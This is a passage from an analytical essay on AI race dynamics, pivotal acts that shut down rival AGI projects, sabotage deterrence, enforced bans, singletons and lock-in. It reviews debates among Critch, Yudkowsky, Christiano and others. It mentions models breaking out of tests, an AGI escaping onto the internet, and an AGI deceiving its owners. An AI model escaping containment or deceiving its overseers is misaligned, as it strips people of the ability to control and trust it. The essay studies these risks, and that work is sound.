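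ChinaTalk is fairly optimistic that America could slow down without losing its lead. If Chinese developers gain about six months from following American companies, and those companies hold their new models back for an extra six months, the followers lose about as much as the leaders. Limits on computing power also slow progress less than they might seem to, because each further step in capability needs several times as much computing power as the last. If each step needs three times as much, a company that gave up half its computing power would fall back by less than two-thirds of a step. ChinaTalk still expects such limits to use up part of the lead.

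Amodei published a second essay on pacing on November 30. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that Amodei seems to think a slowdown within the US could make the risk very small. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. He would resume research only if China refused, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. Lifland and Amodei differ mainly over how long alignment will take. The more generous estimates of the lead might cover one year of alignment work, but no measured lead is close to ten years.

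### Can a short lead grow into a long one?

The first company whose AI can do AI research might pull away from everyone else in capability, but faster research alone wouldn't lengthen its lead in time. Suppose research doubles in speed once a company reaches a certain level, and the leader gets there six months before its rival. In those six months the leader does what used to be a year's work. The rival then reaches the same level and does that work in the next six months. The gap in capability has doubled, but the rival is still six months behind.

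The lead grows only if the rival improves more slowly after reaching the same level, for instance because it has fewer chips or no better models to learn from. This is more plausible for a Chinese rival than for another American company. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. The difference between the two leading American companies is smaller, although Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold.

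Faster research could also help without lengthening the lead, because the leader could do more safety work in the same time. If AI doubled the speed of all the safety work, the six months required by a 50% tax would shrink to three. If half of the work were human review that AI couldn't speed up, the safety work would take four and a half months. Adding a two-month act would bring the total to six and a half months, just inside a seven-month lead.

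There is some evidence that research is speeding up. Amodei is alarmed mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "high" for its ability to accelerate AI development. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks other companies will find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

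The evidence against a runaway lead is more direct. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. In November, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work, and none, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of employees. AISI's estimates of the cyber gap fell between 2025 and mid-2026, whereas a compounding lead should have made them rise.

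Even if research accelerates, a careful developer might not be free to use the advantage. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei now proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under such a law, American companies would give up the fastest way to extend their lead over China, because Amodei thinks it is also the kind of progress they are least able to make safely.

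## How would rivals and governments respond to a plan to stop everyone else?

A plan to stop all rivals gives them a reason to speed up, sabotage the leader or ask their governments to intervene. They may also learn of the plan years before the leader can carry it out. Estimates of the lead in months leave this out, because they are based on rivals keeping the same pace whatever the leader is planning.

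### What the plan does to the people who hold it

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch wrote two posts against plans of this kind. In the first, he says he thinks that intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm even if nobody ever acts on the intention. He uses the term more narrowly than Arbital, which applies it to any action that makes a large positive difference to the far future. Critch means using AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, and he counts violations of property rights and of the norms of public communication as force. His examples include hacking into competitors' computers to destroy their data, sending out tiny robots to wreck AI hardware, and flooding the media with AI-generated campaigns to get competitors shut down by law. Threatening to do such things also counts.

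He asks readers to imagine hiring for such a project, where everyone on the team has to share, or at least tolerate, a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions will notice and become less willing to cooperate. Team members will also come to distrust each other. A small group can keep up a feeling of "us against the world", but as it grows, people leave for other employers and new recruits voice ordinary opinions that sound like disloyalty. If the team gets a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut the project down or prepare a defence.

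A pivotal act appeals to a careful developer mainly because the developer can use its lead to work on safety. But a team that fears its rivals will stop it first has a reason to cut that work short.

Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, adds a chief executive's point of view. Staff who are willing to break into other companies for the greater good may one day disagree with their employer about what that is. The executive has to wonder whether one of them will leave with the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

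### Frightened rivals

Other developers are likely to find out about the plan, because staff move between companies. Critch expects them to fear for their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and hurt them. They would also see that the winner gets to apply its own theory of alignment to everyone. He thinks both concerns would make them race harder and take more risks.

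Even a small speed-up by a rival could defeat the plan. In the earlier hypothetical example, the leader has 12 months of work left, accepts a 25% safety tax and needs two months for the act, so it finishes after 17 months. Its rival would have an unsafe AGI after 18 months. If fear makes the rival work 10% faster, it finishes after little more than 16 months, before the leader does.

One commenter doubted that intending a pivotal act would add much to the race, because developers already have more than enough reasons to race. Critch wrote in 2022 that the successful AI companies did not seem to believe in pivotal acts, and they have raced anyway. This partly supports the commenter, but a plan to stop everyone else could still make things worse. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after their models broke out of tests. A company would find it harder to pause if it believed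 that the winner would destroy its hardware.

Another commenter argued that a company's initial plan hardly matters, because an aligned AGI could tell its owners whether a pivotal act was wise and talk them into it or out of it. That may be true of the final decision, but Critch's complaint is about the years before an AGI exists to give that advice.

### The step Critch rejects

Critch had heard dozens of people, at least a dozen of them serious, argue that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to make weapons that destroy the other projects' hardware. Like Yudkowsky's argument, theirs starts from the danger that a later project will build an unsafe AGI and cause human extinction.

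Critch accepts the danger, though he would hold the world responsible, not the first group, for letting the later projects continue. He agrees that someone has to stop those projects, but argues that it need not be the company with the first AGI. Before it builds AGI, the company will probably develop other surprising abilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who did not believe in the danger, and they can then help bring in regulation.

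He thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware without large explosions, such as devices that emit a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, for emergencies like an AGI that has escaped onto the internet. But he objects to AI companies planning to build these weapons. Using an AGI for such an attack adds the danger that the AGI is deceiving its owners.

Critics doubted that demonstrations would persuade governments to act. One pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Governments had seen frightening results and had plenty of proposals for regulation, yet the world had not banned it. A ban on dangerous AI should be harder, because everyone understands a plague and no giant industry supports gain-of-function research. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned before they discussed the much harder case of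 AI.

About a year later, the commenter who had made the comparison conceded that events since then were some evidence against it. Governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work, though a ban still looked unlikely.

### Many actors instead of one

Critch agrees that the world has to change course. In his second post, he calls a change large enough to make humanity safe a "pivotal outcome". It can come from a pivotal act, in which one institution imposes the change, or from a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each contribute part of it.

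Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. One company could design the emitters while different governments installed them on their own territory. He admits that the example needs much more detail and asks readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that it would be enough.

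He thinks a process is safer than an act because it can happen piece by piece. He also thinks it is more practical, even though more people have to agree. Nobody would have to alarm the world with a plan to transform it single-handedly, and no laboratory would have to recruit people who think like villains. He does not predict that humanity will manage it.

Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounds less frightening than burning all the GPUs only because Critch left it vague. Yudkowsky argued that something would have to monitor every computer in the world. He asked what violence the plan allowed against countries that refused, who would control the system, and how anyone could be sure that the controllers would stay friendly to the people living under it. He wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank that such plans are scary.

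Another commenter thought that a non-nuclear pulse weapon would still need a chemical warhead, so the network would in effect fire missiles at suspected AIs. Any false alarm would launch a missile, and an American system that suspected an AI in China or Russia would have to fire into another country. The same commenter argued that a simple device with fixed code and few connections can be practically impossible to hack. A different commenter pointed out that a detector of rogue AI could hardly be simple, because it would have to process data from unsafe systems and accept regular updates.

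These objections don't rule out a process, because several governments could agree on a better scheme than this one. But they do show that sharing the work among many actors doesn't remove the coercion. A country that refused to join would face the same emitters as under a pivotal act, and would have far less chance of resisting if most other countries supported the scheme.

A defender of pivotal acts also worried about time. Careful developers will already be slower than careless ones, and each extra institution may slow them further. Flaws are also harder to see in a plan with many steps and participants. The delay is a serious problem if the process begins only when a careful company has AGI and its rivals are months behind. Governments could reduce this problem by starting the parts that don't depend on AGI years earlier.

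### Why states would see a threat to their existence

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano objects that the search for a single pivotal act leads to unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI companies should do. He also thinks aligned AI can greatly reduce the danger without any one decisive act, by speeding up alignment research, providing convincing evidence that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using up the opportunities for rapid growth that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit.

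Pivotal act stories also depend on one AI being overwhelmingly powerful in a world otherwise much like today's. Christiano expects that, by the time an AI can overpower everyone with tiny machines, earlier AIs will have either greatly advanced human technology or killed people in more ordinary ways. The leader would then face rivals and governments with powerful AI of their own.

Christiano also objects that many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses need a decisive strategic advantage. The developer would use this advantage for a fairly limited policy, such as restricting access to powerful computers, but only its intentions would keep the policy limited. The same power would let the developer dictate a new world order, and Christiano thinks existing states would correctly see this as a threat to their existence. He believes Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer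 to take over the world covertly, and how strongly and effectively governments would respond.

A commenter on Critch's first post argued that after a team had melted the world's GPUs, every government would treat it as an enemy, so the team would also need an AI that could defeat their armies. A system that was good only at designing tiny machines would not be enough. Even if the act is narrow, surviving the response takes the broad ability that the developers were trying to avoid.

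Another commenter replied that some acts, such as using an AGI to produce propaganda, might not provoke a military response. But producing propaganda would involve modelling human psychology in detail, which Yudkowsky himself considers one of the most dangerous things an AI could learn to do.

Christiano grants that government restrictions on powerful AI would be an unusual success historically, but he thinks they are still much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is. Preferring a pivotal act to ordinary politics would take extreme confidence about how governments behave, and Christiano sees no sign that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to justify that confidence.

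### Sabotage before the act

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's project before it could produce a superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A state has a reason to attack a rival that is building a superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and kill everyone. If the developer promised to use its AI only for a pivotal act, other states would still fear domination because they could not verify the promise. The developer's safety work might reduce their fear that it would lose control, but only if they believed the work was effective.

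According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), states sabotaging each other's AI projects may be the default outcome. They could begin with cyberattacks or by secretly corrupting a model, and in extreme cases destroy data centres or chip supply chains. The threat of sabotage alone might make states limit their own projects. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, also lists strikes on the energy supply of AI data centres as a possible form of attack.

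The hypothetical leader has only one month to spare, so sabotage that delayed it by six weeks would erase its margin, unless its own government delayed the rival by at least as much. A developer planning a pivotal act would therefore probably need a powerful state's protection, and that state would want a say in how the act was used.

The most detailed criticism here is *Refining MAIM* (2025), which MIRI published in a series whose essays represent only their authors' views. The essay accepts that states won't stay passive, but it questions whether threats of sabotage would produce a stable peace.

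Deterrence needs a red line that the other side can see. Hendrycks's example is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects this to take months and to be noticeable from outside. The essay objects that the research might move too fast for anyone to respond, and that this line leaves almost no margin for error. States could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. A model trained to write better software also becomes better at AI research, so a foreign government would struggle to tell an ordinary product from a dangerous one.

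*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. According to the essay, this is circular because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could threaten other targets instead, but that would be much closer to blackmail.

Sabotage may also slow a project down without stopping it. Developers can notice that something has gone wrong in training and return to an earlier saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games the essay's author had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but neither cyberattacks nor physical strikes ever halted development. The author admits that this is a limited sample.

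If sabotage can only delay a project, a state that expects to gain world dominance may accept the delay and carry on. Its rival would then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which makes a wider war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that AI may make projects much better at resisting cyberattacks and covert sabotage, and deterrence would then rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes.

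*Refining MAIM* argues for drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to monitor, but states would then be preventing advanced AI altogether instead of deterring only its most dangerous uses.

Later in 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and defended the strategy again. The two sides disagree about whether deterrence would be stable, but both expect states to resist a rival's bid for dominance. Successful sabotage would stop a developer from finishing a pivotal act, and if sabotage failed, the developer may face a military response while its most dangerous system is running.

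### Who gives the orders afterwards

If the act succeeds anyway, the AI's owners will have a system that obeys them and can overpower everyone else. They would be tempted to misuse that power, a moral hazard that Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI describes as the obvious disadvantage of such a system. The temptation lasts as long as users can give the AI orders, whereas the developers of a sovereign AI, which pursues its goals without further instructions, are tempted mainly while they are building it.

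Even well-meaning users could go wrong. Wei Dai worries that an AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. He also worries that it could offer them pleasures they can't resist, or sincerely try to help but produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. These problems become more serious as an AI becomes more task-limited, because people make more of the decisions.

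In the discussion of Dai's success stories, another participant told the commenter who had imagined careful developers that good operators make a bad outcome less likely, but that the plan still relies on them just as heavily. The commenter then suggested that such operators might ask the AI for the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, with minimal disruption to the existing order, and tell it to interpret the request as they intended.

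The order supports the other participant's point because it calls for a lasting ability instead of one completed action. Whoever held that ability would have to defend it and keep deciding which projects were unsafe. In the same discussion, Dai pointed out that many people and governments would want to obtain the AI after a forcible shutdown, which would already have destabilised international politics. A project with official approval would face similar temptations, although it might have stronger checks on its staff.

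### The case for keeping the option

Defenders of pivotal acts can accept all of these drawbacks. Their central claim is that AGI will destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless someone stops the other projects, and that milder measures won't prevent this. If they are right, a pivotal act would be better than extinction even if it angered every government.

One defender of pivotal acts argued that a laboratory that refuses to attempt one is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but may make a disaster more likely overall if another laboratory then builds an unaligned AGI. The defender compared this to the US Food and Drug Administration blocking COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm from faulty tests but caused much more harm through the lack of testing.

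The same defender objected to making the subject shameful. Even someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that a pivotal act will prove necessary should want people to think carefully about one in advance. Otherwise a team might have to improvise at the last minute, after years when nobody felt able to discuss the options. This is a good argument for open debate. Critch's evidence about frightened rivals doesn't refute it, because talking about an act is different from preparing one, but rivals may not believe that a company is only talking.

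Some pivotal acts also coerce nobody. Yudkowsky's plan to run fifty researchers as software at many times human speed, so they can work on alignment, takes nothing from rivals. The defender suggested a larger version in which thousands of fast copies monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happens. This is gentler than burning all the GPUs, but the interventions would involve some coercion.

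Even the peaceful version might provoke an attack. Fifty researchers at that speed could do as much thinking as many thousands of ordinary ones, and to outsiders this would look very much like the automated research that Hendrycks proposes as a red line. Other states would respond to what the owners could do with so much research. Critch's objection to force would not apply, but Christiano's point about power would.

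### The premise that decides the dispute

Both sides agree that someone has to prevent unsafe AGI. They disagree mainly about whether governments and companies could do it in time without one developer overpowering the rest. One of Critch's critics argued that the choice should depend on whether aiming for a unilateral act reduces the chance of extinction more than aiming for a joint one. The critic thought a unilateral act was several orders of magnitude more likely to happen, even after accounting for how others would react.

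A developer might try to have it both ways. Another commenter suggested building a safe AGI, asking governments to act, and keeping a unilateral shutdown in reserve. Critch's argument implies that the reserve plan has a price, because it makes the others less willing to cooperate. Suppose that knowledge of the plan cuts the chance of an agreement by a third, and that the act has a 5% chance of working if there is no agreement. These invented figures show how the answer depends on the prospects for an agreement:

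| | Hopeful about agreement | Pessimistic about agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success through agreement alone | 30% | 3% |
| Chance of agreement if the developer has a reserve plan | 20% | 2% |
| Total chance of success with the reserve plan | 24% | about 7% |

The hopeful developer lowers the chance of survival by preparing the act, which would be worth preparing only if it had more than a 12.5% chance of working. The pessimistic developer more than doubles the chance of survival by preparing it, and would gain even if it had little more than a 1% chance of working.

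Nobody has reliable figures for the table. In the discussion of Critch's second post, a supporter of pivotal acts estimated a 2–5% chance that, if the future is saved, pivotal processes will be what saves it. A sceptic gave roughly the same odds to planned pivotal acts.

Pessimism about governments is also not enough to justify a pivotal act, because the developer must be able to align an AI strong enough to carry it out and survive the response. Yudkowsky has become very pessimistic about aligning such an AI too. In a 2023 article in *Time*, he called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, whose members should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. Such a moratorium would be extremely coercive, but governments would enforce it together, before anyone had an AGI to use against the others.

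## Does one decisive act end the competitive pressure or postpone it?

If a pivotal act or a government-enforced moratorium stops the rival projects, careful developers can slow down, but how long they have depends on how it affects rivals. It may only delay them, by destroying hardware they can replace. It may begin a lasting, enforced ban. Or it may leave nobody wanting to race, for example because safe AI already gives people what they would have raced for.

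### The risk over fifty years

The table compares these outcomes using invented figures for the chance that someone deploys an unsafe AGI in a given year.

| Situation | Chance each year | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No act | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| Setback | None for 3 years, then 20% | 79% | Over 99.9% |
| Enforced ban | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| Fading interest in racing | 2% at first, then a tenth lower each year | 12% | 18% |

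At a risk of 20% a year, the chance of getting through ten years is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the ten-year risk is 89%. A three-year setback lowers the ten-year risk slightly and makes almost no difference over fifty years. The ban lowers the risk far more, but a constant 2% annual risk still adds up to 64% over fifty years and 87% over a century.

In the last row, the total risk never rises much above 18%, however long people wait. The yearly chances (2%, 1.8%, 1.62% and so on) shrink so quickly that they add up to only 20%, and the chance of at least one disaster is a little lower than that sum. But if the yearly risk falls for a while and then levels off above zero, the total risk keeps rising. At a steady 0.5% a year, it passes 50% in about 140 years.

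A ban can also weaken, because the spread of AGI know-how that worries Yudkowsky would continue unless the ban also stopped research. If the 2% yearly chance grew by a twentieth each year, it would reach about 22% by the fiftieth year, slightly higher than before the act, and the fifty-year risk would be about 99%.

Burning all the GPUs once would be a setback, because the chip factories and the knowledge would survive. To produce a ban, Yudkowsky's tiny machines would have to stay and burn the replacements. His plan to run fifty researchers as software is harder to place in the table. Rivals would still pose a 20% risk a year, but the researchers need only four days for a century of thinking, and the risk over that time is about a quarter of one per cent.

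### What has to follow a ban

Carlsmith distinguishes solving the alignment problem from avoiding it and handling it. People avoid the problem if they don't build superintelligent AI agents. They handle it if they build such agents and the agents don't take over, even if people get few of the benefits of superintelligence. They solve it if they also get most of those benefits, including some from the agents themselves.

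A ban on superintelligent agents avoids the problem of handling them but doesn't solve it. Carlsmith pointed out that humanity was already avoiding the problem when he wrote, because nobody had built such an agent. To succeed, people must either keep preventing these agents forever or eventually learn to handle them.

Developers who used a superintelligent agent to impose the ban would have handled the problem for that one bounded job, but they might still not know how to get anything else from the agent safely. Carlsmith deliberately sets a higher standard than safe access to some minimal ability that people could use to make the world safer.

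He also thinks large numbers of fast AI agents only somewhat smarter than humans might provide many of the benefits of stronger AI, and he expects them to be notably safer. A ban on anything stronger would then be easier to keep, because its members would give up less. This is one of the few ways an enforced ban might lead interest in racing to fade.

If people plan to solve the problem eventually rather than keep avoiding it, they have to decide when to stop waiting. Suppose a successor AI launched today has a 50% chance of being sound, and the ban has a 2% chance of failing each year. Waiting a year is worthwhile only if the extra research raises the chance of soundness above about 51%, because 0.98 × 51% is roughly 50%. They should launch once research no longer improves the odds faster than the risk of the ban failing reduces them.

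*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* gives a reason to think the ban must also cover aligned AGI. Its author expects the first aligned AGIs to follow their owners' orders. If AI improves fairly slowly, these systems won't be able to melt the world's GPUs. A pivotal act would then mean hacking rival projects and monitoring everyone afterwards, which could fail or lead to nuclear war, so the owners might hold back. If they did, more groups would acquire AGIs able to improve themselves. Eventually someone would order one to hide, build up its strength and attack, and whoever attacked first would probably win.

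A commenter saw a contradiction here. Abilities that could defeat everyone in a first strike could also have carried out a pivotal act, so the act can't be so hard. The author agreed that the abilities are the same, but thought a successful act could still be bloody and dangerous, so scrupulous owners would put it off and the worst owner would strike first. The argument therefore relies on a guess about how owners would behave, since the technology would allow either outcome.

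After the discussion, the author thought the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before that could happen. The author hopes they will declare a global moratorium, enforce it with their AGI and share the benefits. They would then work out how to make an AI that shares human values, and launch it as an autonomous sovereign before someone ruthless took control. The launch would end the need for enforcement, but nobody could reverse it, and another commenter objected that the values might be wrong. People don't agree on which values are right, and large changes can have effects nobody foresees, as the industrial revolution did on the climate.

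### Pressure from inside the winning group

The groups in that plan would still have a reason to hurry, since they fear that someone ruthless will take over. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* argues that there can be a reason to hurry even when every outside threat has gone. The author makes very generous assumptions to isolate this one problem:

1. A project makes people more intelligent, one generation at a time. As a precaution, it gives each new version of the treatment to only a quarter of the group.
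2. The group builds a limited AI that runs its members as software and gives them unlimited time to think. The AI keeps everyone calm and sane, and guarantees that any later AI will pursue exactly the goal they choose.
3. The limited AI will let them launch a sovereign AI if a majority votes for it. A majority can also take away members' votes, in case the treatment has side effects.
4. The newest generation realises that the treatment has changed its values. If the others find out, they may take away its vote.
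5. A popular design for a sovereign AI already exists, and nobody has found a serious flaw in it. The group had planned to study it at length, but the newest generation now wants to launch it at once.

If the newest generation waits, it could lose its say over details such as who can switch off the sovereign AI. It might admit that its values have changed and hope for a good outcome. But it might also convince the group not to wait, because its members are the most capable minds in the group and probably among the most persuasive. They could even argue truthfully that waiting is dangerous, since later generations may also have changed values and may hide it.

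This fear could change the result of the earlier calculation. Suppose the newest generation sees a 30% chance each year of losing its vote, and thinks that would be as bad as the ban failing. If the sovereign now has a 50% chance of being sound, another year of study is worth it to them only if it raises that chance above 73%, since 0.98 × 0.7 × 73% is about 50%. For everyone else, raising it to about 51% would be enough.

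An early launch is dangerous because the design may have a flaw that nobody has noticed. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. One prominent version of this idea would give extra influence to people who value others' suffering for its own sake, and nobody noticed this for years. People who can make an AI pursue a chosen goal may also be bad at finding flaws in the goal, just as engineers who can put a man on the moon may be bad at predicting how that will affect society.

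The author concedes that every detail makes the scenario less likely. It is a counterexample to the claim that no such path exists, so it doesn't show how often one would arise. A second example needs far fewer assumptions. Ordinary voters control the limited AI, and launching a sovereign takes two thirds of the vote. The majority that favours one design is shrinking every year, so it launches that design while it still has the votes.

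A group could adopt stricter rules before the act, such as requiring the same result in several votes held decades apart, so that rushing a single vote would bring no advantage. But a faction in a hurry would also try to repeal those rules, so the limited AI would have to enforce a constitution that nobody could change.

In its original title, the post described a "pivotal act AI" that might not buy a lot of time. One commenter objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time is not pivotal. Another replied that Arbital's plan for fifty fast researchers counts as pivotal even if the researchers fail, and the first commenter accepted this. The author changed the title anyway, because "pivotal act" implies that launching the limited AI was good. In the scenario, it might not be, because the group could avoid extinction by rival AI and then successfully launch something worse.

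The author later described an act that most people would call good. With the UN Security Council's permission, a man called Dave launches an AI that shuts down every unauthorised project and saves humanity from near-certain extinction. Political pressure then forces voters to choose a sovereign AI quickly. All the candidates are sound except one, which would keep people so contented that humanity would gently die out over a few dozen generations. Dave's AI can't warn them, because he had made it safer to build by limiting it to strictly necessary tasks and ruling out any discussion of the choice.

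### Enforcement without an end date

If launching a sovereign AI is too risky, people could try to keep the ban permanently. This would need what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, which are all closer to an enforced ban. It could also be a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another, which is close to the case where nobody wants to race.

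Any singleton can solve problems that a world of independent powers cannot, including arms races. Some people think that only a singleton could protect careful people from a subtler kind of competition, in which those who plan only for the short term, or whose values are easy to pass on to machines, adopt each new AI first and gain a little more of the world each time. This would continue after a ban on unsafe AGI if many actors were still allowed to use advanced AI. The counterargument is that a singleton could reduce the danger of any technology by blocking it, so the fact that it would help here doesn't show that it is the only remedy.

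A more general argument appears in Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People have drawn many good ones and some mixed ones, but so far none that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one such black ball, and that civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation if it draws one while the world stays as it is now. Bostrom gives the present world three relevant features:

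- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Unsafe AGI could be worse in one respect. Few people would want to blow up a city, but a developer who wrongly believed an AGI was safe could deploy it for money or prestige.

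Bostrom argues that the only remedies general enough to cover most black balls are extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance between them. He illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. Under the hypothesis, a single superpower could also supply the governance by imposing a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. That is very close to a pivotal act followed by permanent enforcement.

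A ban on unsafe AGI might not need anything so intrusive at first. *Please don't win the AI race* points out that training AI models takes enormous computing resources, which makes a moratorium enforceable. Inspectors could watch data centres instead of people. Enforcement would still take years, and would probably need to grow from a treaty between the United States and China into a global agreement. If better algorithms let people train dangerous systems on smaller machines, inspectors would have to watch more machines, bringing the ban closer to the panopticon.

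Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, or that its remedies would be worth their drawbacks. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) was more sceptical. He doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance. But Bostrom also argues against waiting until a danger is obvious, because a surveillance system takes many years to build, international agreements can take decades, and the warning may come only days before the harm.

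### The price of permanence

A singleton makes everyone's future depend on one system. If one state among many adopts a ruinous system, others may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. None of this can happen under a singleton, because there are no other states. Bostrom adds that surveillance and other security technology might let a singleton prevent every challenge from within and so last forever.

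Researchers call such permanence lock-in, meaning that a feature of the world will very probably persist for a very long time. *What is lock-in?* quotes this definition from the physicist Jess Riedel, co-author of *AGI and Lock-in* with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman. By this definition, an AGI singleton whose values don't change has locked those values in. AI could make this easier than it has been for human rulers, who die and leave power to people with different views. Software doesn't have to age, and someone can compare a copy with the original to check for changes.

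To push the ban's 2% yearly chance of failure towards zero by force, its enforcers would have to become harder to defy every year. But being able to defy the ban also lets people escape bad enforcers. If people lose interest in racing, the total risk can stay low without removing that escape, because nobody has to be forced. A peaceful pivotal act that made safe AI attractive enough for this to happen would be better than one that made disobedience impossible, although nobody has described such a peaceful act in much detail.

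### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, which is probably the closest historical parallel to a single developer having AGI. Spies in the American project helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb, but Bostrom reports that the Soviets would have succeeded without them a year or two later. Perfect secrecy would therefore have extended the American lead from four years to five or six.

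During those years, Americans considered two ways of making the lead permanent. In 1946 the government proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The United States would give up its bombs once controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. Others argued for war, or the threat of war, while only the United States had the bomb, but the government didn't adopt that policy. An AGI developer that offered to give up its power after a pivotal act would face the same disagreement over who goes first.

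Many of the people who built the bomb had justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get one first, yet they continued after Germany's defeat. After the war, many of them favoured international control, but they had little influence because politicians and officials now made nuclear policy. The developers of a powerful AI may likewise find that someone else decides how to use it and when to stop.

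The arms race continued without a ban, and the two superpowers had about 70,000 warheads between them at the peak in 1986. Yet by the mid-1960s each could retaliate after a surprise attack, which made the standoff more stable, and treaties helped keep the number of nuclear states to nine. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* mentions this as a reason for hope about a world with several AGIs, but also notes that few countries are involved. Historians still disagree about how much luck it took to avoid nuclear war.

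Nuclear deterrence works on people who can decide not to fire, but an unsafe AGI might act against its owner's wishes. A country can also keep a bomb for decades without using it, whereas Yudkowsky's premise is that a single deployment of unsafe AGI is enough to kill everyone. If he is right, it is little reassurance that the world has survived with nine nuclear powers.

The bomb was also a poor tool for enforcing a ban because it couldn't find hidden laboratories or watch them for years. A sufficiently capable AGI might do both. But AGI would be harder to contain in one respect. Every bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. Training a frontier model also takes a very large number of chips, but a thief can copy the finished model.

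The United States had four years to act, and its government chose not to use force. AI developers' measured leads range from about seven weeks to seven months, so a similarly hesitant government or company would have far less time to change its mind.

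## Can defensive technology replace matching the capabilities of unsafe AI?

Careful developers who can't stop their rivals might still make the rivals' AI less dangerous. Protecting something sometimes takes less ability than attacking it. An ordinary laptop can encrypt a message so well that no existing computer could find the key by trial and error. If protection were always this easy, a slow and costly safe AI could hold off a much stronger unsafe one as long as it was good at defence, even if it lagged behind at everything else.

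Defence-dominant technology makes protecting cheaper or easier relative to attacking. Plans that rely on it don't involve destroying anyone's computers, so they should frighten rivals less than a pivotal act would. But if a country builds a very good missile shield, its neighbours may still worry that it now feels free to attack them.

### Building the protection first

The underlying principle is differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. It says that people should delay technologies that increase the risk of catastrophe and speed up those that reduce it. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) recommend the principle to governments, charities and companies that fund research. Their precedent is climate policy, which has favoured low-emission technologies over dirtier ones. They suggest finding technologies in other fields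 that reduce the risks from others or can safely replace them, and then changing the order in which they arrive. For example, a fast way to make vaccines is much more useful if it arrives before a new way to design viruses than if it arrives five years after.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, turned a similar idea into a political programme. He set it out in "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He calls the programme d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin argues that where attacking is easy, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe until someone offers to protect them and stays in charge permanently. He therefore wants protection that doesn't depend on a central authority, and would rather make potential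 victims harder to harm than hunt down every attacker. His examples include clean indoor air, secure software and tools for judging information.

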